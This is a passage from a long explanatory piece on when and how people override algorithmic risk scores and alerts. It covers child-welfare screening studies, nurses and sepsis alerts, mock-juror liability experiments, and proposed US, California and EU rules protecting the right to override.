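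One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, detained a man with a low risk score because he was carrying a high-capacity gun magazine. She may have thought the score underestimated his chance of being arrested again, or she may have accepted that the chance was low but considered the possible harm too great. If it was the second, she reframed the question from how likely he was to be arrested again to how much harm he could do. Data on violent arrests could help test the first reason, but the second also depends on how much risk of a shooting justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted.

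Courts could more easily tell why judges depart from bail recommendations if judges recorded whether they doubted the prediction or gave weight to something else. Judges in Kentucky could override a recommendation by saying a few words to a court officer over the phone, such as "flight risk". A defendant could not tell from those words whether to dispute the facts, the prediction or the judge's priorities.

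## Child-protection workers who depart from risk scores

The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decides which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Its supervisors had to document their reasons when they overrode the most serious risk label, a stricter rule than Kentucky's judges faced. Research has reflected better on the agency's workers than on the bail judges.

### How the agency screens a call

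A teacher, relative or neighbour phones the county's hotline about a child. A call screener takes down the details, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the agency investigates, a social worker visits the home, which may lead to help for the family or foster care for the child. State law requires an investigation for some calls, such as those alleging sexual abuse, so workers have no discretion over them.

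In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each call a score from 1 to 20. The first version used two models. One predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. The other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it investigated. Both used county records, including past child-welfare reports, criminal history and use of public services. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

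Screeners and supervisors were free to disagree with most scores. But when a child's foster-care score reached 18, the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, and only a supervisor could decide against it.

### Workers who were shown the wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because some database queries wrongly returned zeros. A family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the displayed scores were the same or close, but some were far off. A "correct" score here means the one the model should have displayed, which could still be a poor guide to the child's situation.

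The comparison covered 11,802 calls. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the children whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the screen, they would have investigated children with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the children they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

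Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all children the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Below the highest scores, they investigated children whose scores were too high about as often as children whose scores were correct.

The workers could catch many of these errors because they had better information than the tool was using. They had heard the caller's account, and the county's data system still showed them the family's true history. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. They could correct an error without noticing that the tool was malfunctioning. For example, a screener who saw five earlier reports in a family's records could decide to investigate without wondering why the score was low.

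The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped workers spot the zeros, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records.

The workers did not ignore the tool altogether. The agency investigated about 45% of children before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. Among children whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. These children were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right, so the displayed score can't fully explain the rise. The tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

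Workers can catch a broken score more easily than they can improve on a working one. A long record of reports gives them an obvious reason to doubt a score only if the score leaves that record out. The study therefore shows that workers can protect families from a technical fault, but it provides less evidence about their overrides when the tool works properly.

### Whether workers reduced racial disparities

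*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a policy the county never adopted, under which the agency would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. The study found that this policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and White children, compared with the actual gap of 9 points.

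The original records sometimes gave several children the same identifier, so the county then supplied better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows their figures, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
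| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, investigating at 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, investigating only mandatory cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The policy based on a score of 15 would have investigated many more children than the workers did, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the policy in the last row, which investigated only mandatory cases, would have reached far fewer children than they did, and its gap would still have been larger than theirs. The number of children investigated therefore probably doesn't explain the difference on its own.

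The first row shows that the gap was almost the same before workers had the tool, so they may have kept judging cases much as they had before. The data can't show that the tool narrowed the gap, since the county introduced it for everyone at once and other policies were changing too.

Interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 offer a possible explanation. Many thought the tool gave families high scores for having a long record with public services. A family that uses public clinics appears in county data, while one that pays for private therapy may not. Earlier research suggests that Black families have more of these records on average, so workers who gave those records less weight would narrow the racial gap even without considering race. Some workers also deliberately allowed for the possibility that callers were quicker to report Black families.

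The workers' theory may be only partly right. According to the county's documentation, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The interviews also took place about three years after the decisions they were meant to explain.

A smaller gap is not always fairer, either. If the Black children in these calls were more often in danger, investigating fewer of them could leave some unprotected, and the study could not distinguish warranted differences from unwarranted ones. Its accuracy results also changed with better data. The original analysis found that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the better data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

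### Overrides that answer a different question

Those accuracy figures depend on what counts as a right decision. In this study, a decision to investigate counted as right only if the child entered foster care within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate counted as right if neither happened.

The workers were mostly asking whether the child was safe now. They wanted to know whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether a parent was using drugs. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

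This reframing can make a good override look like a mistake. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener consider a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. By then the county had a newer version of the tool, which recommended against investigating. The screener thought the allegation was serious and wanted to override the recommendation. If the agency investigated, the mother started giving the medicine again, and nobody made another report, the study's measure would count the successful investigation as an error.

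Conversely, one screener wanted to close a report on a family that had scored 20, the maximum, after several earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. The child was already in custody, so the screener thought a visit to the family home would do no good. If the child later entered foster care, closing the report would count as a missed case.

Workers also doubted that the events the tool predicted, foster care placement and repeat reports, were good signs of abuse. They pointed out that a teenager who has not been abused may enter foster care after a conflict with a parent. The agency's involvement makes removal more likely, since only the agency can remove a child. A second report might concern a new problem, or come from a former partner seeking revenge. The tool's designers dropped the prediction of repeat reports in 2018.

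The workers may still be wrong, even if their aim differed from the tool's. The designers had chosen a two-year prediction partly to make workers think beyond immediate danger, since a child who is safe today may still suffer years of neglect. Children with higher scores on the newer version had more hospital stays for injuries, so the score carried information about safety. If workers can answer every apparent error by saying they had a different aim, nobody can find out when they are wrong. A fair test needs an outcome that both the workers and the tool's designers would accept.

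Even a perfect measure of danger might not identify the best family to help. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) study caseworkers who can give a housing place to only one of two households. Suppose one household has a welfare level of 20 and would gain 5 from the place, while the other has a level of 40 and would gain 15. Under a rule that favours the most vulnerable, the first household gets the place. A caseworker who overrides the rule and gives it to the second produces 10 more units of welfare, although the first household is still worse off.

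In one model, caseworkers have a limited number of overrides and have to decide when to use them. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing and a 50% chance that it would gain 12 units on average. Saving the override is therefore worth 6 units, so the caseworker should use it on the first case only for a gain of at least 6. Records from homelessness services in St Louis fit the general idea, since caseworkers overrode more often in favour of a type of housing when places in it had just become free. But the records don't show how much each household would have gained.

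### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county and judged the results by children's hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's designers controlled. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams deciding whether to investigate could see risk scores for only one group. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again.

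A team of about five workers discussed each report after one of them read the allegation aloud. The tool's score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance, and a score of 20 meant 48%. No score required an investigation. Workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they could use it.

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and drug-related visits. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. Admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, though this was less certain (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in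 advance but not this way of combining them, so the overall result is encouraging but not conclusive.

With the score, the teams investigated different families at each level of risk, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who could safely be left alone.

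The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When workers had the score, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The score summarised a family's past, which may have freed the team to ask what had changed. A high score was not always a reason for another visit, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. The benefits appeared almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

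The researchers found no clear effect on foster-care placements or repeat reports, the two events that Allegheny's first tool predicted, though the trial was too small to detect moderate changes in placements. Someone who had looked only at these two measures would have concluded that the tool achieved nothing.

The racial results are less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had fewer than 30. Differences in harm between disadvantaged children and others also appeared to shrink by half or more, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a software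 error.

### The simulated comparison with automation

State law prevented the researchers from letting the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened:

1. They ranked the children in the group without scores by their hidden scores and selected the top 30%, about the share that teams investigated.
2. Where this rule agreed with the team's decision, they used the child's real hospital record.
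3. Where the team had investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
4. Where the rule would have investigated but the team had not, they reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit, and repeated the calculation with different benefits.

The third step favours the algorithm, because it assumes that skipping those visits would have harmed nobody. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule at any realistic size of benefit. The difference could easily be due to chance, so this evidence on harm does not justify the paper's firm statement that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. There is better evidence that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams did without the score.

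The simulation is also a weak test of automation in general, because a system built to decide alone would presumably use the current allegation as well as the family's history.

A second calculation addressed whether the county should have made investigations mandatory at the highest scores, as Allegheny did. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and only about 0.1 above average with it. Workers free to ignore the score had already found most of the children a mandatory rule might have caught.

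### Changing what goes into the algorithm

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the Midwest whose staff used four algorithms every day. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* reports their finding that relying too heavily on algorithms to support bureaucratic processes can damage workers' discretion.

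Workers who can't reject an output may still be able to change it by changing the inputs, which people often call *gaming* the algorithm. Suppose a caseworker rates a child's needs on a form, and only children with at least 20 points receive extra support. If the total is 18 but the caseworker is sure that the child needs help, they may raise one of the ratings by two points. This has the same effect as an override, but the worker appears in the records to have followed the algorithm.

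Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found informal overrides of this kind among officers who prepare risk scores for bail hearings. Many of the people she interviewed said they had done things they understood to change a tool's inputs or outputs. It can be hard to tell gaming from interpretation. Virginia's tool counts defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he didn't care whether the job appeared on any tax form, because he thought the point was whether the person's time had some structure.

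Virginia's officers could also override a recommendation openly by giving the court a written justification, so a lack of formal discretion is not the only reason for changing inputs. Interpreting "employed" generously may leave no trace, so it can attract less scrutiny than an open override.

An agency also can't check whether hidden overrides were correct, and it may conclude that the algorithm works well because its staff seem to agree with it. If developers later train a new model on the altered ratings, it will learn the workers' adjustments as if they were facts about the children.

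### Why these workers look better than the judges

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concluded that most research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. The child-protection studies are an exception, probably in part because the workers had more information than the mid-Atlantic bail judges, who had little beyond a written report. Child-protection workers had a fresh account from the caller, and an Allegheny supervisor could send someone to make a preliminary check on the family.

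Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. A screener had already gathered the facts and made a recommendation before the supervisor decided.

Teamwork may also have helped. At least two people considered each report in Allegheny, and screeners often discussed difficult ones across their cubicles. In Colorado, the whole team had to agree. Larger teams there showed greater gains in fairness on some measures, but the researchers did not assign team size at random or compare teams with individuals working alone. Teamwork does not give everyone a real say, though. One Allegheny caseworker complained of having "very limited power" over the final decision.

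The studies also measured different things. The mid-Atlantic judges were legally required to assess the same outcome their algorithm predicted. Child-protection workers have a broader task, and their results looked best when researchers used hospital records instead of the outcome the score predicts. The Colorado trial also tested whether workers decide better with a score than without one. A team could benefit from a score overall and still be wrong in many of the cases where workers depart from it.

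Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. The newer workers were not necessarily wrong to follow the scores. But staff turnover in child welfare is high, so an agency could eventually have few people left who learned to judge a family's records without a score.

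## Nurses, sepsis alerts and the legal right to override

Child-protection workers could reject most risk scores without asking anyone, but Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, believed she had to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override. She also believed she could face discipline if she was mistaken. When an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia, which can disturb the white blood cell count that doctors also use as a sign of infection. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and increase his costs. The test came back negative, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

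The medical center described its rules differently, saying that it recommended the protocol but did not require it, and that a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said that nurses faced discipline for an override only if it was "blatantly against standards of care". But a nurse still has to guess how managers would judge an override that went wrong, and would find out only after a patient had been harmed.

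It isn't clear that Beebe should have refused the blood test, even though the alert was false. If missing a case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, a nurse needs to be more than 98% sure that an alert is false to justify skipping the test. Adam Hart's case in Henderson was different because the protocol there called for intravenous fluids, which could have harmed a patient with failing kidneys. If giving fluids wrongly is as bad as withholding them wrongly, a nurse needs to be only a little more than 50% sure that the alert is false to justify withholding them. A hospital could therefore sensibly require a blood test after a sepsis alert but let bedside staff decide whether to give fluids.

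### Why agreeing costs less than disagreeing

In Henderson, Hart could have followed the protocol without explaining himself. To refuse, he had to argue with the nurse in charge while the patient needed help quickly, and his clinical objection at first came across as defiance, according to Scientific American.

Overriding an alert can take more work than complying with it, even when nobody argues. Suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to draw blood, but 15 to reach a physician, explain the objection and record the decision. A nurse who overrides a false alert spends five extra minutes and takes the risk of being wrong, but spares the patient an unnecessary test. On a short-staffed ward, even a nurse who is almost certain that the alert is false has a reason to comply.

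National Nurses United, a large American nurses' union, asked 1,042 registered nurses about such conflicts. Twenty-four percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm on their own, 31% said they could not override it, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the union campaigns for restrictions on these tools and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

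The number of alerts adds to the pressure. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. If a nurse received 12 alerts in a shift and spent 10 minutes on each, the checks would take two hours, with half of that time spent on false alarms.

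Independent tests suggest that some sepsis tools are much less accurate than Mitchell estimated. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Dismissing every flag would have been right 88% of the time, but it would still have done more harm than good if a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless test.

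Vague alerts are harder to check. In 2023, UC Davis gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe said its alerts reported changes in these signs without specifics and often didn't lead to anything. Managers had told nurses it could help them detect strokes caused by bleeding, but she pointed out that slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking usually appear before these signs change, and the device measured none of them. UC Davis dropped it after a trial of about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

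Beebe had tried to contest the device before it arrived. As a union representative, she used a clause in the nurses' contract to request a formal discussion with managers. She asked how the sensor would work on different body types and how fast nurses would have to respond, and she says she got few clear answers. She also felt that managers saw nurses who asked these questions as resistant to technology.

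Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe how these demands can accumulate over a shift. Their report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. Susan had asked for the night off, but she has to work because she could find nobody with the power to override the scheduling system. A remote nurse whose name she never learns interrupts her with an alert about another patient. She also corrects AI-written summaries and orders, and by morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

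The composite draws attention to overrides that a study of one alert would miss, though it cannot show how many nurses have days like this. Susan can correct a patient's chart, but she has no control over the system that decides how many nurses are on duty, even though staffing affects how much time she has to check the chart. Wells and Park also find that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when one makes an error.

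Employers also use AI to monitor staff. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser, told CalMatters that she has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). A similar system could count how often each nurse overrides alerts. Nurses who expected managers to treat a high count as poor performance would have another reason to follow the alerts.

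This pressure could weaken the judgement hospitals depend on. Clinicians told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues who are punished for overriding AI will come to rely on it more. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, said newer nurses who grew up with digital technology often trust the algorithm over their own observations. That is one trainer's impression, but it fits the finding that less experienced child-abuse screeners followed risk scores more closely.

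### The case for responding quickly

Hospitals reply that their staff remain in charge. Hart's hospital described AI as one of many tools that support its care teams' judgement. Kaiser said that its care teams still make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and monitors its systems. Epic says studies in clinical settings found that its sepsis model improved outcomes. It also says a second version performs better.

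There is also good evidence that ignoring alerts can be dangerous. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals. They followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients.

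The study did not assign quick responses at random. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases first, and those patients might have done better anyway. All the patients in this analysis also had sepsis, so it does not measure the effects of false alerts. Most importantly for nurses such as Beebe, the clinicians evaluated the alert and decided whether they agreed with it. The result therefore supports checking a flagged patient promptly, but does not justify starting treatment without that check.

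Another early-warning system, Concern, calculates a patient's risk level from patterns in nurses' behaviour. A team at Columbia University noticed that nurses check patients more often, and write notes such as "seems off", before those patients get worse. Early results suggested that Concern gave warning between 5 and 26 hours sooner than traditional methods. In a trial of more than 60,000 hospital stays, Rossetti and colleagues (2025) found that patients' risk of death was about one-third lower when their care teams could see its risk levels.

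Nurses may find it easier to work with Concern because it passes their worries to doctors instead of contradicting them. Patricia Dykes, who directs research on patient safety at Brigham & Women's Hospital, said a score of "at risk" prompts nurses to work out what is happening. But the system depends on nurses continuing to act on their suspicions. If they started waiting for a score before checking on a patient, the score would be based on less information.

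Some hospital leaders share the nurses' criticisms. Suchi Saria, who leads the Johns Hopkins laboratory behind TREWS, told Scientific American that a tool should show which signals triggered an alert. She said people won't work with an AI they can't understand, just as they wouldn't work with a new colleague they couldn't understand. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist for Stanford Health Care, said that hospitals should ask nurses before doctors and believe the nurse when the two disagree. Shah had staffed his own data-science team only with doctors until Stanford's chief nursing officer objected.

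### How jurors treat a rejected warning

Clinicians also have to consider what a court might think of an override. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

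| | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, but the radiologist did not accept the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with having no AI, rejecting a correct AI finding increased the share who sided with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. The radiologist had little protection when the AI had made the same mistake, since the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

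Some participants also learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. This made them more forgiving of a radiologist who had rejected one, at least in the case of the bleed. Hospitals could record the error rate and give it to staff, so that a radiologist could show that rejecting findings was a normal part of using the tool.

In a follow-up experiment by Bernstein's team, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result available. Only about half did so when the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with it. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect doctors in court, even though it did not make them more accurate in the heart-sound trial.

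Mock jurors who read a short description do not hear expert witnesses or deliberate, so these percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The direction of the effect still gives radiologists a reason to accept findings they doubt. Suppose a radiologist doubts 100 findings, of which 2 are correct. Rejecting them all spares 98 patients an unnecessary follow-up scan but gives the other two a strong case against the radiologist. Accepting them all leads to 98 unnecessary scans, but few patients sue over a scan that finds nothing wrong. A radiologist worried about blame could reasonably accept every finding, even if rejecting most of them would be better medicine.

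Bail judges face a similar imbalance, since an algorithm's warning makes it easier to blame them for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly detaining one.

### The Right to Override Act

Federal and California lawmakers have tried to make it safer for health workers to disagree with algorithmic recommendations. The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill published by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, would apply to almost any employer of health professionals, including schools with a nurse's office. It would also protect insurance staff who decide whether to pay for treatment. Its definition of AI systems includes tools based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data.

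Employers would need a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient. A policy that made nurses wait an hour for a physician to approve an override might not meet this requirement. But the right would apply only within a person's *scope of practice*, the tasks their licence allows. Hart could object to the fluids, but it was still up to the physician to choose dopamine.

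The bill would also require training on how and when to override a system. Each employer would have to set up an AI committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including union representatives where staff have a union. The committee would meet at least every three months, and the employer would have to review its suggestions and any reports of outputs that staff often needed to override. Meetings like the one about the BioButton, which Beebe had to rely on her union contract to get, would become routine.

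The bill would bar employers from punishing anyone for an override that followed the policy. Banned punishments include dismissal, worse schedules, poor performance reviews, missed promotions and lost training opportunities. A separate section would protect people who complain, give evidence or discuss a possible violation with a colleague. The Department of Labor could fine employers up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times as much for repeated ones. Workers could also sue, even if they had signed an arbitration clause before the dispute.

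The bill would prohibit employers from sharing *override data*, meaning records of who followed or departed from the AI, if the data concerned an identifiable person or small group. This would make it harder to rank nurses by how often they comply. Employers could still review how well the AI performed, so a hospital could find that nurses had correctly rejected most of a tool's alerts on one ward.

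The same limits could make it harder to help individual nurses. Bail judges differed in how well they chose their overrides, and nurses probably do too. A nurse whose overrides are usually mistaken needs to know this, and a supervisor may be the best person to explain it. The bill does not prohibit collecting the data, but it is unclear whether giving that supervisor the nurse's record would count as sharing. An explicit exception for confidential feedback would solve the problem without allowing managers to use the record for discipline.

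The limits do not apply to malpractice cases, so override data could also appear in court. Under another section, the Act would not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. A hospital could not demote a radiologist for rejecting a finding if the radiologist had followed its policy, but a patient's lawyer could still show jurors the rejected finding. The bill would do little about the incentive that Bernstein and colleagues measured.

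The Right to Override Act is still a proposal. Its text dates from the 2025 session of the 119th Congress. If the bill does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### California's bill and the governor's veto

California came closer to creating a right to override. Liz Ortega, a Democrat in the state Assembly, introduced Assembly Bill 2575 in February 2026. In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, she said health workers were in a "double bind" because they risked blame if they followed a mistaken AI and retaliation if they overrode it. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and Health Access California and the digital rights group Oakland Privacy supported it.

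The early version of the bill would have prohibited employers from using technology to replace a worker's professional judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). It would also have required health facilities to tell staff and affected patients what went into each tool, how its developers had tested it and what its known risks were. The committee removed the prohibition and the duty to inform patients in April, and legislators dropped the remaining disclosure duties in August.

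GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final text, which had two main parts. The table compares its worker protections with those in the federal bill.

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Protects workers who override | Yes | Yes |
| Protects workers who follow the AI | No | Yes |
| Test for retaliation | Employer acted because of the override | Employer acted solely because of the override or reliance |
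| Limits on override data | Yes | No |
| Who handles complaints about retaliation | Department of Labor, or a court | State Labor Commissioner |

The word "solely" would have weakened the California protection, because an employer could have argued that it also had another reason, such as a nurse's lateness or failure to meet the standard of care. Workers would still have had to follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept an AI's output or not to override it.

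It is unclear how this exception would have applied at UC Davis. A rule that nurses must draw blood after every AI alert looks like a requirement to accept the output. A hospital might have avoided the problem by ordering a blood test for every patient with a fever and a fast heart rate, without mentioning the AI. A nurse who skipped the test would then have been departing from an ordinary medical protocol, even if the same patients had to be tested.

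The other part of the bill concerned lawsuits against companies that develop AI tools and organisations that choose or deploy them. Suppose a tool fails to flag a patient's sepsis, a nurse relies on it, and the patient is seriously harmed. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the developer's mistake and the harm. If the court agreed, the developer would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have barred the developer from making that argument.

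The developer could still have asked for the blame to be shared, and jurors could have found the tool 70% responsible and the nurse 30%, for example. Developers could also have presented evidence of reasonable precautions, such as clear warnings about a tool's limitations. The provision would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual clinicians, so it would not have protected the radiologists in the mock trials.

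### Why hospitals and doctors opposed it

The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, joined hospitals, insurers and the state Chamber of Commerce in opposing the bill. In a letter to senators (California Hospital Association, *AB 2575*, 2026), the coalition argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to reject outputs that might save lives. A hospital that disciplined or retrained someone after a harmful override could have faced legal liability. The coalition added that complying would cost organisations of any size much the same, so the burden would fall most heavily on hospitals serving poor patients.

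The worry about discipline is well founded, because a right that protected every override would also protect careless ones, and the trials with doctors show that people often reject good advice. But the final text kept the duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for a negligent override if it could show that the negligence was the reason. Ortega made the same point, telling Capitol Weekly that nurses "must still follow the standard of care".

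Technology companies objected to the early version for a different reason. TechNet and two other groups argued that tumour-detection software had already replaced part of radiologists' judgement, to patients' benefit, so a ban on replacing judgement could discourage useful tools. They also feared that the rules would cover scheduling and note-taking software. Legislators largely accepted these criticisms, removing the ban and narrowing the definition to systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

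Cost was another issue. State agencies estimated in July that the bill would cost the public health department between $1.8 million and $3.6 million a year and the Labor Commissioner between $3 million and $7 million. Legislators later removed the remaining disclosure duties, so the final version would probably have cost less.

Both houses passed the bill on 31 August 2026. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* quotes Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, who called nurses "the last line of defense" and said that corporations wanted machines to overrule them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Legislators could override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. That would take 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly, where the final version received 51.

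Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill's authors had tried to prevent this. Under the final text, the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, and a retaliation decision would not have settled a malpractice case.

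The objection still has some force. If a hospital claimed it had dismissed a nurse for a dangerous override, the Commissioner would need to judge whether that was the true reason, which is hard to do without some idea of whether the override was dangerous. A panel with clinical members could have advised on such cases. Newsom's veto message did not discuss the provision on lawsuits, which would not have involved the Commissioner.

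On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care. It also prohibits AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licensed professionals. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, points out that California has strengthened the principle that judgement belongs to the clinician but has not adopted the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree. A nurse in Beebe's position can now cite her hospital's legal duty to preserve her judgement, but she would have to rely on other protections if the hospital punished her for using it.

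### Human oversight under Article 14

European law approaches the problem through the design of the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people responsible for oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

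- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This comes closer to addressing Beebe's problem, since an alert can have a working "dismiss" button that a nurse is afraid to press. But unlike the two American bills, neither article specifically bans punishing someone for an override. European workers would have to rely on employment law for that protection.

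Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices. Many sepsis alerts would probably fall into the second group.

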